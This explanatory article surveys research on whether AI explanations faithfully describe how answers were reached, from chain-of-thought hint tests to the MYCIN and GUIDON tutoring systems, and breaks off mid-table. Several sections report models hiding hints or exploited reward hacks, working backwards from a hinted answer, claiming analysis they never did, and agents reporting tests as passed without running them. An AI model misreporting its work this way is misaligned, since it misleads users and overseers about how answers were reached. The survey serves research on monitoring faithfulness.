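# Does separating problem solving from explanation make AI outputs more faithful?

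## What a faithful explanation is, and how solving and explaining can be separated

In many AI systems, one part, the solver, works out an answer or carries out a task, and another part, the explainer, writes an account of it for the user. Tutoring programs of the late 1970s already had this division, and coding agents in 2026 have it too. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the solver reached the answer or did the task. Separating the two jobs might make explanations more or less faithful, and much depends on what information one part passes to the other.

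Suppose a student asks an AI tutor to solve 3x + 7 = 22. The tutor looks up x = 5 in an answer key, then replies that subtracting 7 from both sides gives 3x = 15, and dividing by 3 gives x = 5. This derivation is valid. It is also plausible, meaning that a reader would find it convincing. But it is unfaithful as an account of how the tutor found the answer, because the tutor didn't use the algebra to find it.

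Whether the reply is honest depends on its wording. "To solve this, subtract 7 from both sides" teaches a method without making any claim about what the tutor did. "I subtracted 7 from both sides" is a misstatement, because the tutor never took that step. Not mentioning the answer key is at most an omission, which means leaving out something that shaped the result and that the reader would need. The student may not need to know about the key, but a school deciding whether the tutor can handle equations outside the key does.

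A model's false explanation of its own reasoning isn't necessarily a lie. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It found two computations running in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit. But when asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests this happens because the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide.

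A wrong answer can also have a faithful explanation. A tutor that drops a minus sign and reports its mistaken steps exactly has explained its wrong answer faithfully. McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, found that the least accurate of three models had the highest faithfulness score on medical exam questions given without worked examples, though they used only 20 questions and the error margins were wide.

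Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, offer a stricter definition with four conditions. The stated steps must be causally relevant, so that replacing one with its negation would change the answer. The conclusion must depend on the stated reasoning. The account must be complete and disclose every critical cause. The reasoning should be sound by the standards of logic or law. They concede that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly and say so, and the botched tutor above shows why the definition should leave it out. A complete explanation need not list every internal calculation, only the causes that mattered.

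### Process, trace and explanation

The process is the computation that produced the answer. The solver usually records steps along the way, such as the rules it applied or the program code it wrote, and this record is the trace. The explanation is what the user reads.

In language models, the usual trace is a chain of thought, text in which the model reasons step by step before answering. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before a separate visible answer. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a rule scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, it does not directly reward a readable or true trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) takes up this concern from earlier work.

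Faithfulness can fail between process and trace, or between trace and explanation. There is a process–trace gap when the written steps don't match the computation. McMillan and colleagues describe an experiment in which models choosing between two candidates for a nursing job consistently favoured women, even after the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, yet cited qualifications and never gender. In a trace–explanation gap, the model tells the user something different from what it wrote in its steps. For example, it might write in its hidden reasoning that it is relying on a leaked answer key, then tell the user it reached the answer through careful analysis.

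Both can occur in the same set of answers. When reasoning models followed a misleading hint, Young found words referring to the hint only in the hidden reasoning about 55 percent of the time, and in neither the reasoning nor the visible answer about 12 percent of the time.

The gaps differ in how easy they are to check. *Faithful and Useful Explanations by Large Language Models* (Lyu, 2024) distinguishes faithfulness to a model's underlying reasoning, which is usually unknown, from faithfulness to an explicit source, such as the document a summary should match. Anyone who has the trace can check the trace–explanation gap by comparing the two texts. Checking a trace against a neural network's computation requires looking inside the network. Anthropic reported in 2025 that this took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of tens of words, and captured only a fraction of the computation.

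### What an explainer cannot recover

An explainer that receives only the trace can lose information about the process, and it cannot create any. Information theory states this as the data processing inequality:

I(process; explanation) ≤ I(process; trace)

Here I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are unrelated. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) loosely states the principle that post-processing cannot increase information.

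Suppose the tutor looks up half its answers and derives the other half, so a reader with no other information has one bit of uncertainty about the source of any given answer. If the trace mentions the answer key in half of the lookups and never otherwise, it provides about 0.31 bits of information about the source. An explainer that passes on every mention preserves all of that information, while one that cuts the mentions for tidiness preserves none. An explainer working from the trace alone can't provide more information about the source than the trace does, however large the model or careful the prompt.

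*Probe Before You Preach* (2026) proves a closely related result for algebra tutoring. Two different misconceptions can lead a student to the same wrong answer. If a model has only the question and that answer, no amount of written reasoning will add information about which misconception the student holds. Looking at the student's working or asking another question can help.

The inequality assumes that the explainer works from the trace alone. If the explainer also has the log or access to the solver's internal state, the ceiling rises to the information that all its inputs carry together. An explainer that is the same model as the solver might in principle have access to that state, but the addition example shows that it may not use that access.

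The inequality's other limit is that it measures information rather than truth. An explainer could write "derived" whenever the trace shows a lookup and "looked up" whenever it shows a derivation. No information would be lost, because a reader who knew about the swap could reverse it, but every statement would be false. The inequality therefore caps how much an explainer can reveal, but it doesn't prevent the explainer from adding false statements of its own.

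### Where designers make the cut

A design separates solving from explaining if different components, models, passes or stages do the two jobs. Designers have done this in at least six ways. In the last two, the solver is an agent, a language model that acts by running commands, editing files or calling other software.

| Cut between | What the solver leaves behind | What the explainer writes |
|---|---|---|
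| Symbolic solver and text generator | Fired rules, equations or proof steps | Sentences built from that record |
| Language model and program runner | Program code and the result of running it | The code itself, or text based on it |
| Hidden reasoning and visible answer | A long chain of thought | The reply, sometimes with a summary of the reasoning |
| Two separately trained models | Reasoning text from one model | A reply from the other |
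| Agent and final report | Reasoning, changed files and a log of actions | A message telling the user what the agent did |
| One agent and the next | Results and working notes | A handoff, the text that passes results or instructions on |

Where a system separates solving from explaining determines which gap is the main risk. In a symbolic solver, the fired rules are the process, so the process–trace gap almost closes and the risk moves to the text generator. A program runner closes that gap only partly. In Lyu's method, a language model translates a question into a symbolic program, which a deterministic solver then executes. The answer follows from the program, but why the model wrote that program remains as opaque as before.

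Both gaps remain with hidden reasoning and with a pair of separately trained models. An agent's log, which is written by the surrounding software and not by the AI, establishes what the agent did but not why. Handoffs between agents create several cuts in a row, and the inequality applies at each one. Information lost at one handoff therefore stays lost unless a later agent goes back to the files. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) similarly applies the inequality across successive stages of a language model's processing.

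The natural comparison is a system without this separation, in which the user reads the model's chain of thought directly. The trace and the explanation are then the same text, so any unfaithfulness is a mismatch between that text and the process that produced the answer. Testing whether separation itself helps requires giving the same problems to separated and unseparated versions of a system and scoring both in the same way, which few studies have done.

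### Driving the answer and naming its cause

People use "faithful" for two properties, and a text can have either without the other. A text is causally faithful if the answer depends on it, and explanatorily faithful if it names what the answer depended on.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the causal property as a requirement that information flow from the prompt to the answer only through the chain of thought. This property is valuable, but a chain of thought can have it and still be an incomplete account. Barez and colleagues describe a triangle problem whose prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy the line into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning where the line came from. The answer may well depend on that step, but the text does not give the reason for the step.

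An explanation can also be faithful without having affected the answer. If the tutor with the answer key says afterwards "I looked it up", the remark accurately explains the answer but had no effect on it. An explanation is therefore not unfaithful just because it comes after the answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses "post-hoc reasoning" for a narrower fault, in which a model works backwards from an answer already fixed and constructs steps to justify it, instead of giving the causes that led to it.

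Most of the separations in the table put the explanation after the answer. In those cases the explanation cannot have influenced the answer, though the trace may have, so only the explanatory property applies to the explanation. McMillan and colleagues model the answer and the explanation as two outputs of the same causes, including the model's parameters, the question, the prompt and chance. The two outputs need not depend on those causes in the same way.

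### Three ways of measuring faithfulness

The hint test adds a clue to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours option C, and compares the model's answer with its answer without the clue. If the clue changed the answer, the researcher checks whether the model mentions the clue. Checking the hidden reasoning tests for the process–trace gap, while checking the visible answer tests for both gaps together, without distinguishing between them.

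The great advantage of planting a clue is that the experimenter knows one real cause of the answer. But a model that always admits to the clue may still leave out every other influence, as Barez and colleagues point out. The measured faithfulness also depends on the judge. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three automatic judges over the same 10,276 cases and got faithfulness rates between 70 and 83 percent. The rates differed largely because some judges accepted a mention of the clue, while the strictest checked whether the model treated it as a reason.

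A variant of the test inserts a random word into the question and, if the prediction changes, looks for that word in the explanation. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, point out that an explanation that repeats the whole question verbatim always passes. They instead measure correlation, so a model scores well only if it is more likely to mention words that affected its prediction than words that didn't.

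Researchers can also alter the reasoning trace and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting chains of thought short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing the text, as summarised in *Lie to Me* (2026). If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the reasoning, it probably did not depend on the reasoning. *RFEval* (2026) gives the model counterfactual reasoning and requires both that the model's stance shifts and that its reasoning and answer are coherent before and after the intervention.

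These tests check for the causal property but provide little evidence about the explanatory one. They can mislead even about the causal property. If "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted from a derivation of √144, a model may still answer 12 because it has another route to the same fact. An answer may also change only because the edited text is unlike anything the model would have written, a confound that Barez and colleagues call an open challenge. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) notes that tests on a whole chain don't show which steps the model relied on. The method also doesn't work on an explanation that comes after the answer, because editing the explanation can't change the answer.

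Agents allow a more direct check, because a user can compare an agent's report with its log. Checking the report's claims against the log finds misstatements, such as a claim that all tests passed when the agent never ran them. Checking the logged actions against the report finds omissions, such as a deleted file that the report doesn't mention. Looking for omissions takes judgement, because a useful report must leave out nearly everything, and somebody has to decide which omissions a user would have minded. The log also records actions but not motives, so if an agent skips a test because it expects the test to fail, neither the test nor the decision to skip it appears in the log.

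## The case without separation: a model whose reasoning text is also its explanation

When a user reads a model's chain of thought directly, the only gap is between that text and the process that actually produced the answer. Researchers have measured this gap in several ways, and a separated design has to improve on their results.

### Hints that change the answer and go unmentioned

The main tests date from 2023. Turpin and colleagues biased language models towards particular answers, for instance by giving them worked examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that the answers shifted, but the models' reasoning did not mention the bias.

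In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the reasoning text instead of the prompt. They cut off a 175-billion-parameter model's chains of thought after each sentence in turn to see whether the model would already give its final answer. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 percent of the time on a set of algebra word problems.

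The researchers also planted mistakes in the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30 percent of a population own a television, 24 percent of those own at least four, and the model must find the share of the whole population that owns at least four. The answer is 24 percent of 30 percent, or 7.2 percent. After the researchers' software changed the 24 to 20 in the reasoning, the model went on to calculate 6 percent, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67 percent. Here the written steps clearly affected the answer. On most tasks, though, larger models relied on their reasoning less than smaller ones did, perhaps because they could answer without it.

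Chen and colleagues applied the hint test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Some hints were social, such as an expert's opinion or a claim about the model's own earlier answer. Others included metadata containing an answer key, a snippet of grading code, and an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. According to *Lie to Me*, when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

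The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Training on final answers made the models somewhat more faithful, but the improvement levelled off. When models learned in training to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

Other studies have found much higher rates for the same model. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59 percent of the time, against 7 percent for a non-reasoning DeepSeek model. *Lie to Me* reused Chen's six hint categories and found a rate of 74.8 percent for R1 and between 39.7 and 89.9 percent for eleven other models. Its hints were more explicit than Chen's, its judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the version of R1 may have changed. The 25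 and 39 percent figures therefore depend heavily on the set-up. Even at 74.8 percent, R1 did not mention the hint in about a quarter of the answers that a hint had changed.

How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on the kind of hint. In *Lie to Me*, models acknowledged the unauthorised answer key 79.4 percent of the time, but a claim about their own earlier answer only 35.5 percent of the time. The same paper describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Anyone who judges competence from the reasoning text could therefore overestimate it, for example by crediting a tutor with algebra skill when it relied on a correct hint it didn't mention.

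### Whether an omitted hint makes the text unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a short text has to compress a computation spread across a whole network and will leave out some causes. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80 percent of the relevant chains of thought did not mention the hint. Replacing each of these chains with three dots changed more than 20 percent of the answers in many settings, and 60 percent in one, so the chains had contributed to the answers.

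This is evidence of causal faithfulness but not of explanatory faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava also found that hints could influence the answer through the reasoning text without being mentioned in it. A reader of that text sees steps the model used, but not why it took them.

For their second argument, they generated 128 chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* chains would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance rose to nearly 90 percent for one model at *k* = 16. They interpret the rise as a sign of compression, since more attempts should not help a model whose explanations were truly unfaithful.

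But that figure is possible even if each chain rarely mentions the hint. If each chain independently had a 13 percent chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in sixteen chains would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 percent. A user normally reads only one chain, and would see no mention of the hint 87 percent of the time. For hints placed in metadata or in visual marks, extra samples made little difference.

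Their objection shows that leaving out the hint doesn't prove the stated steps are fictitious, but it is still an omission for a user who needed to know about the hint.

### Contradictory answers without any hint

Ordinary questions might not contain anything like a planted hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning on plain factual questions. They built 4,834 pairs of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", in which one answer must be yes and the other no. Fifteen models answered each question ten times, reasoning step by step.

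One pair of questions compares the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no, and its reasoning text placed India in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered no again, but this time the reasoning left out the hemispheres and said that "south of" means little for places so far apart. In 200 attempts at each question, the model answered no to the first 99 percent of the time and to the second 63 percent of the time. Each chain looks reasonable alone, so a reader would have to see both to notice the contradiction, which shows that the stated geography can't be the whole reason for the answers.

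Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair only if it met three conditions:

- Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards yes or towards no across the whole group of similar questions.
- The less accurate question was the one on which that lean gave the wrong answer.

By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49 percent of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37 percent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget on 0.04 percent (two pairs).

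These rates are far lower than those from hint tests, but the denominators differ. Hint-test rates cover only answers that a known influence has changed. The reversed-question rates cover every pair of questions, and most pairs may have no hidden influence to report. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can therefore fail to mention three-quarters of the hints that sway it and still almost never contradict itself on questions without hints.

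Some of the contradictions might arise because rewording a question changes which facts a model recalls. Its reasoning text could then be an accurate account of reasoning from different facts each time. For a typical model, about half of the flagged pairs involved only changed facts, such as two release dates for the same film. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that models select these facts to fit an answer, because the errors favour one answer, but they haven't established whether the preference for that answer causes the errors or results from them. In another 18 percent of pairs, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, which faulty recall can't explain. Ambiguous questions had also inflated their earlier results, and better filtering lowered the range across models from 3.2–19.6 percent to 0.04–13.5 percent.

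The same paper contains a clearer misstatement, from competition mathematics. The problem asks for which *n* the equation 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ* has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, found that it failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards, though its chain of thought contains no such examination. The final answer, *n* = 1, was correct, but in a separate chat the same model judged the step invalid. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for discounting a bad answer than for certifying a good one.

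### Answers that settle before the reasoning ends

Two studies from 2026 tracked a model's answer while the model was still writing. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from partial chains of thought, using three methods. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, estimated the answer without relying on what the text stated. Forced answering interrupted the reasoning and made the model answer immediately. A monitor, a second language model, read the text so far and named the answer the text pointed to, or declined if the text didn't point to one yet.

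If the probe can identify the answer long before the monitor can, the model is writing as if the answer were still open. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, and they measured it by comparing how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the course of a chain. For R1, the two slopes differed by 0.417 on MMLU, where most questions need only recall, and by 0.012 on the much harder GPQA. On the hard questions, then, the text revealed the answer about as fast as it formed inside the model. For GPT-OSS the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so the gap was smaller on the harder questions but did not disappear.

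On an MMLU question about what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe predicted R1's final choice with over 90 percent confidence before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times while the probe's estimate did not change.

Some of the text that follows an early answer can still be accurate. A student who sees the answer at once may still check the other options, and a written record of those checks would be accurate. The probe also shows only that the answer can be read from the activations, and the model might still have abandoned it. But the text misleads the reader by sounding uncertain when one option was far ahead from the start.

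In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence of a model's reasoning. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, changed its answer on only 32 percent of questions. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average.

The title fits some tasks much better than others. Not counting brief flips, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on about 1 percent of questions about which software tool to use, a third of multiple-choice questions, and just over three-quarters of mathematics problems with numerical answers. So for most of the mathematics problems, at least some of the reasoning came before the decision. On harder benchmarks, an average of 32 to 67 percent of the reasoning text came after the last change.

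Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a similar tail by corrupting individual steps in the reasoning of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Steps beyond a point 70 to 85 percent of the way through a chain had little or negative effect on the answer. On school arithmetic, corrupting steps removed nearly all of two models' confidence in the right answer. But the third model, Gemma, got a logic task right 99 percent of the time, and corrupting its reasoning on that task made it more confident in the right answer.

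### Where the text tracks a real change

Reasoning models often write "wait" and turn back, or announce a sudden realisation. These remarks seem to be more than decoration, since they are less common when the model is sure of its answer throughout. In R1's MMLU chains, Boppana and colleagues found 20 such remarks per thousand steps where the probe's confidence stayed at 90 percent or more from start to finish, and 45 in the rest.

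So written reconsiderations are weak evidence of real uncertainty, since even the most confident chains had almost half as many. Individual remarks are also hard to match to specific internal shifts. On MMLU, R1's reconsiderations were twice as common after a sudden shift in the probe's estimate, but on GPQA they weren't. GPT-OSS's remarks tended to come before the shift, so writing the doubt down may have helped cause it.

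Individual cases can be much clearer. On a question about what a line of Python 3 code outputs, R1 first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 it considered how the two versions differ and corrected itself, and the probe's estimate moved at about the same time. A user reading that chain would have learned when and why the answer changed.

### Adding 36 and 59

These studies infer the process from behaviour or from a probe, but Anthropic traced part of the computation itself when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum at about 92. Another path found that the sum ends in 5, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always does. Together these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This method doesn't need to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, because the rough estimate already supplies the tens.

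When asked how it added 36 and 59, the model described the carrying method. That method is sound, and a pupil could learn from it, but it doesn't match anything the tracing found.

In that exchange the explanation came after the answer, but reasoning written beforehand can go wrong in a similar way. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found that the model internally computed the square root of 64, as its text implied. Another problem required multiplying the cosine of a large number by 5, and the model couldn't easily calculate the cosine. When the prompt included a hint that the final answer was 4, the model worked backwards and wrote 0.8 for the cosine. The final answer may well have depended on that 0.8, even though the model had derived it from the hint.

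Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from human writing but learned to do arithmetic by other means. If so, solving and explaining can be separate abilities inside one model, even when nobody designed them that way. Training can improve either ability without connecting it to the other, and the user of such a model has no record of what passed between them.

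## GUIDON: teaching medicine from the rules of the expert system MYCIN

The expert systems of the 1970s kept a much better record of their reasoning than a language model does. An expert system solves problems in a narrow field by applying rules that its builders collected from specialists. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University, used about 450 rules to identify the likely causes of serious infections and recommend drugs. In 1979 William Clancey completed GUIDON, a separate program that taught medical students from those rules and from MYCIN's record of applying them.

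MYCIN solved the problems and GUIDON explained the solutions. Because MYCIN was a symbolic system, its trace matched its actual reasoning almost exactly, so any flaws in the explanations had to have another cause.

### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

A MYCIN rule links a set of conditions to a conclusion. Rule 543 has four conditions: the patient has meningitis, the evidence about its cause is only circumstantial, the infection is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. If all four hold, the rule adds evidence for several organisms, including *E. coli* (0.4) and *Klebsiella* (0.2). These numbers, called certainty factors, range from −1 to 1 and measure how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion.

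MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To find the organism, it looked up every rule that could identify one, then treated each rule's conditions as new goals. When it needed a fact about the patient, it asked the user.

*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) reproduces a consultation about a patient, J. Smith. MYCIN's 23rd question is whether Smith is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The user types WHY, and MYCIN prints rule 343, which states that a patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed. A second WHY produces rule 395, which states that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids. A third produces rule 543, which links corticosteroids to *E. coli*. Each WHY moves one step up the chain of goals that led to the question.

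The user then answers no. After the consultation, the user asks how MYCIN concluded that Smith had not received steroids, and the program cites rule 395. WHY looks up the rule that MYCIN is trying to apply, and HOW looks up a rule that it has already applied. Both answers come directly from the trace and are faithful to the program.

Understanding the three printed rules requires a good deal of medical knowledge, however. The chain makes sense to a reader who knows that steroids weaken the immune system, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection, but this link is not in any of the three rules.

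### A tutor with its own rules

A student could in principle have learned from MYCIN directly, but Clancey argued in *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* (1979) that this would be inefficient, because the student would need to ask an exhaustive series of questions to uncover all the reasoning. Learning from MYCIN directly would have been the natural alternative without the separation to test against GUIDON, but Clancey based his argument on the design and did not report a trial.

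GUIDON had about 200 tutoring rules, which controlled what to discuss, when to interrupt and how to phrase a question. These were stored separately from the medical rules. MYCIN solved each case before the lesson began, and GUIDON received the full trace as a tree of goals and rules, including the rules that had failed and the conditions that had made them fail. GUIDON could also read the medical rules themselves and some notes that medical experts had attached to them.

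In one lesson, the patient has serious burns and suspected meningitis, and the student must work out which organisms might be responsible. The student asks why the burns are relevant. GUIDON answers that they help establish *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as a possible cause, and cites rule 578. Unsure what to do next, the student types HELP, and GUIDON suggests finding out whether the infection is bacterial, fungal, viral or tuberculous.

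It arrived at this suggestion in three steps:

1. The earlier question about burns had set a variable that kept track of the current topic. A tutoring rule used that variable to select rule 578, the medical rule about burns.
2. GUIDON checked the four conditions of rule 578: meningitis, no organisms visible in a stained sample, a bacterial infection and serious burns. Only the type of infection was still unsettled, and settling it required other medical rules.
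3. Another tutoring rule covered this situation, in which one condition remains to be worked out and the student has no further facts to request for the rule itself. It made GUIDON suggest that condition and open a discussion of it.

The student next asks for the patient's white blood cell count. GUIDON finds that the count is relevant to the type of infection and supplies the figure.

Later the student proposes three organisms, including *Pseudomonas*, and GUIDON estimates which rules the student used. The patient's burns, low white cell count and hospital-acquired infection all point to *Pseudomonas*. The last two findings also point to *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, which the student has not mentioned. GUIDON therefore credits the student with the rule about burns but not the rules about the other two findings, an inference it could not make from the correct diagnosis alone.

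Keeping the two sets of rules apart also made the tutor reusable. In *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, Clancey (1986) describes replacing the medical rules with those of SACON, an expert system for structural engineering. After about an hour of adjustments, the tutor could use the same tutoring rules to discuss the shape of a floor section.

### Black-box and glass-box experts

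GUIDON could do all this because MYCIN was a glass-box expert, a solver whose steps another program or a person can inspect. A black-box expert gives answers without usable steps. The standard contrast is SOPHIE, a 1970s electronics tutor by John Seely Brown and colleagues in which students looked for faults in a simulated circuit.

A circuit simulator can test a student's suspicion that a particular resistor has failed. It calculates the voltages that this fault would cause, and if the student has measured different ones, the suspicion must be wrong. But the simulator solves equations for the circuit, whereas a technician reasons from one component to the next. Printing the equations would describe the calculation faithfully but would be little help to someone learning to find faults, so a tutor built on a simulator needs another source for its explanations.

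MYCIN's rules seemed to avoid this problem because they came from physicians and used medical terms. *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction* (1984), a chapter drawn partly from a report by Clancey and Bruce Buchanan, recalls that the MYCIN group at first thought only teaching skill was missing. In August 1978, Brown asked the group what GUIDON was meant to convey beyond a chain of inferences, and what makes a rule "click".

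### The tetracycline rule

One of MYCIN's rules is "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Tetracycline is an antibiotic that binds to growing bones and teeth, a process called chelation, and permanently discolours the teeth. Because people consider this discolouration undesirable, doctors avoid giving the drug to young children. The rule includes only the patient's age and the instruction not to prescribe, without the reasons that connect them. Clancey's 1986 account gives the age limit as seven, and neither version of the rule contains anything that would help a reader decide which number is right.

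The people who wrote the rule had not deliberately removed the middle steps. Clancey found that physicians often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting steps they consciously took. Chelation works the same way in every child, so a doctor doesn't need to think it through each time. Clancey calls such rules "compiled", meaning they have evolved to leave out steps that ordinary cases don't require.

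A student needs those steps for at least two reasons. They make the rule easier to remember, and they show when to break it. If a child has a dangerous infection and tetracycline is the only drug available, treating the infection matters more than avoiding stained teeth, but a doctor who knows only the rule would withhold the drug.

Some cases fall outside MYCIN's rules. Unusual winds once carried the fungus *Coccidioides* to the San Francisco Bay Area, where it caused meningitis in people who had not travelled to the San Joaquin Valley, the usual place to catch it. A physician who understood how the disease spreads could make sense of these cases, but MYCIN could not diagnose them from its rules.

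The printed rule is faithful even though it leaves out the medical reason. That reason influenced the people who devised the rule, but MYCIN only compared the patient's age with a number. If the program had given the child's teeth as its reason for rejecting tetracycline, the explanation would have been medically correct but wrong about how the program reached its decision, just as when the algebra tutor with an answer key claims to have subtracted 7 from both sides.

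The trace did not contain these reasons, so medical experts had to supply them separately. For instance, a note attached to rule 578 explains that the surface of a burn is sterile at first, but that bacteria have invaded the tissue beneath by the fifth day. GUIDON could print this fixed text but could not reason with it.

Clancey also wrote a small program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by fitting each to a general story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule linking alcoholism to *Diplococcus*, the program explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. The reader still had to know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat. XPLAIN and REX, described in the next section, took this further by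 using a second reasoning process to build explanations.

Adding reasons raises the question of where to stop, since an explanation of chelation could continue into the chemistry of molecular bonds. Clancey answers that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches something they already understand, such as why stained teeth are undesirable. But a satisfying explanation may be false. Medical students used to learn that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited that explanation, though it still works as a memory aid.

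### Strategy hidden in the order of the rules

The printed rules also lacked a method of diagnosis. MYCIN's rule about alcoholism has five conditions: the patient has meningitis, the evidence is circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. All five look the same on the screen, but only the last is evidence for the organisms in the conclusion. The first three control when MYCIN pursues the rule, and the age condition prevents it from asking whether a child is an alcoholic.

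This led GUIDON to reject a reasonable answer. In a session that Clancey calls pivotal, a student suggested *Neisseria meningitidis* as the cause of a 34-year-old's infection, citing the patient's age. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for that conclusion. But MYCIN had a rule linking ages 15 to 55 with *Neisseria*, and age was the medical evidence in that rule. The rule had not fired because MYCIN had not yet resolved its other conditions, and GUIDON could not identify which condition was the medical evidence.

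GUIDON's reply matched the trace, which contained no conclusion about *Neisseria* at that stage, but it misinformed the student about medicine. The student had probably thought of meningitis as soon as a few early facts suggested it. MYCIN would consider *Neisseria* only after working through all the evidence for meningitis and for a bacterial cause.

An accurate explanation of why MYCIN asked its questions in a particular order could still be useless. The program tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It considered alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543.

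Other parts of the order did reflect a plan. Clancey listed MYCIN's goals in the order the program settled them and found that it first determined whether there was an infection, then whether the infection was meningitis, then whether the meningitis was bacterial, and finally which bacteria to treat. The trace contained this information, but a researcher had to analyze the whole rule set to extract it.

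Without the reasons and the plan, a student faced more than 400 loosely connected rules. The rule for interpreting protein in the spinal fluid divides the readings into five ranges and gives certainty factors for different types of meningitis in each range. An expert summarised it by saying that low protein suggests a viral infection and high protein suggests a bacterial, fungal or tuberculous one. More generally, low protein suggests a short-term process and high protein a severe or long-lasting one, because infection stimulates protein production. A student could remember that principle far more easily than the rule's ranges and certainty factors.

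*Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction* says that students who learn MYCIN's rules are left with an "easily forgotten" model of the disease. The designers reached this judgement by building the tutor and studying its dialogues, not by testing what students remembered. The rejected *Neisseria* answer is firmer evidence because anyone can compare GUIDON's reply with the rule, but it is a single case.

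### NEOMYCIN and HERACLES

Clancey's analysis separated four kinds of knowledge that people may draw on when they explain a decision. Applied to tetracycline, they give four different answers to the same "why":

| Kind of knowledge | What a physician might answer | Present in MYCIN's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The child is too young for tetracycline | Yes |
| Structure | Age is one of several patient factors, like pregnancy, that can rule out a drug | No |
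| Strategy | This is the point at which to check for reasons against each drug | No |
| Support | The drug would discolour the child's teeth | No |

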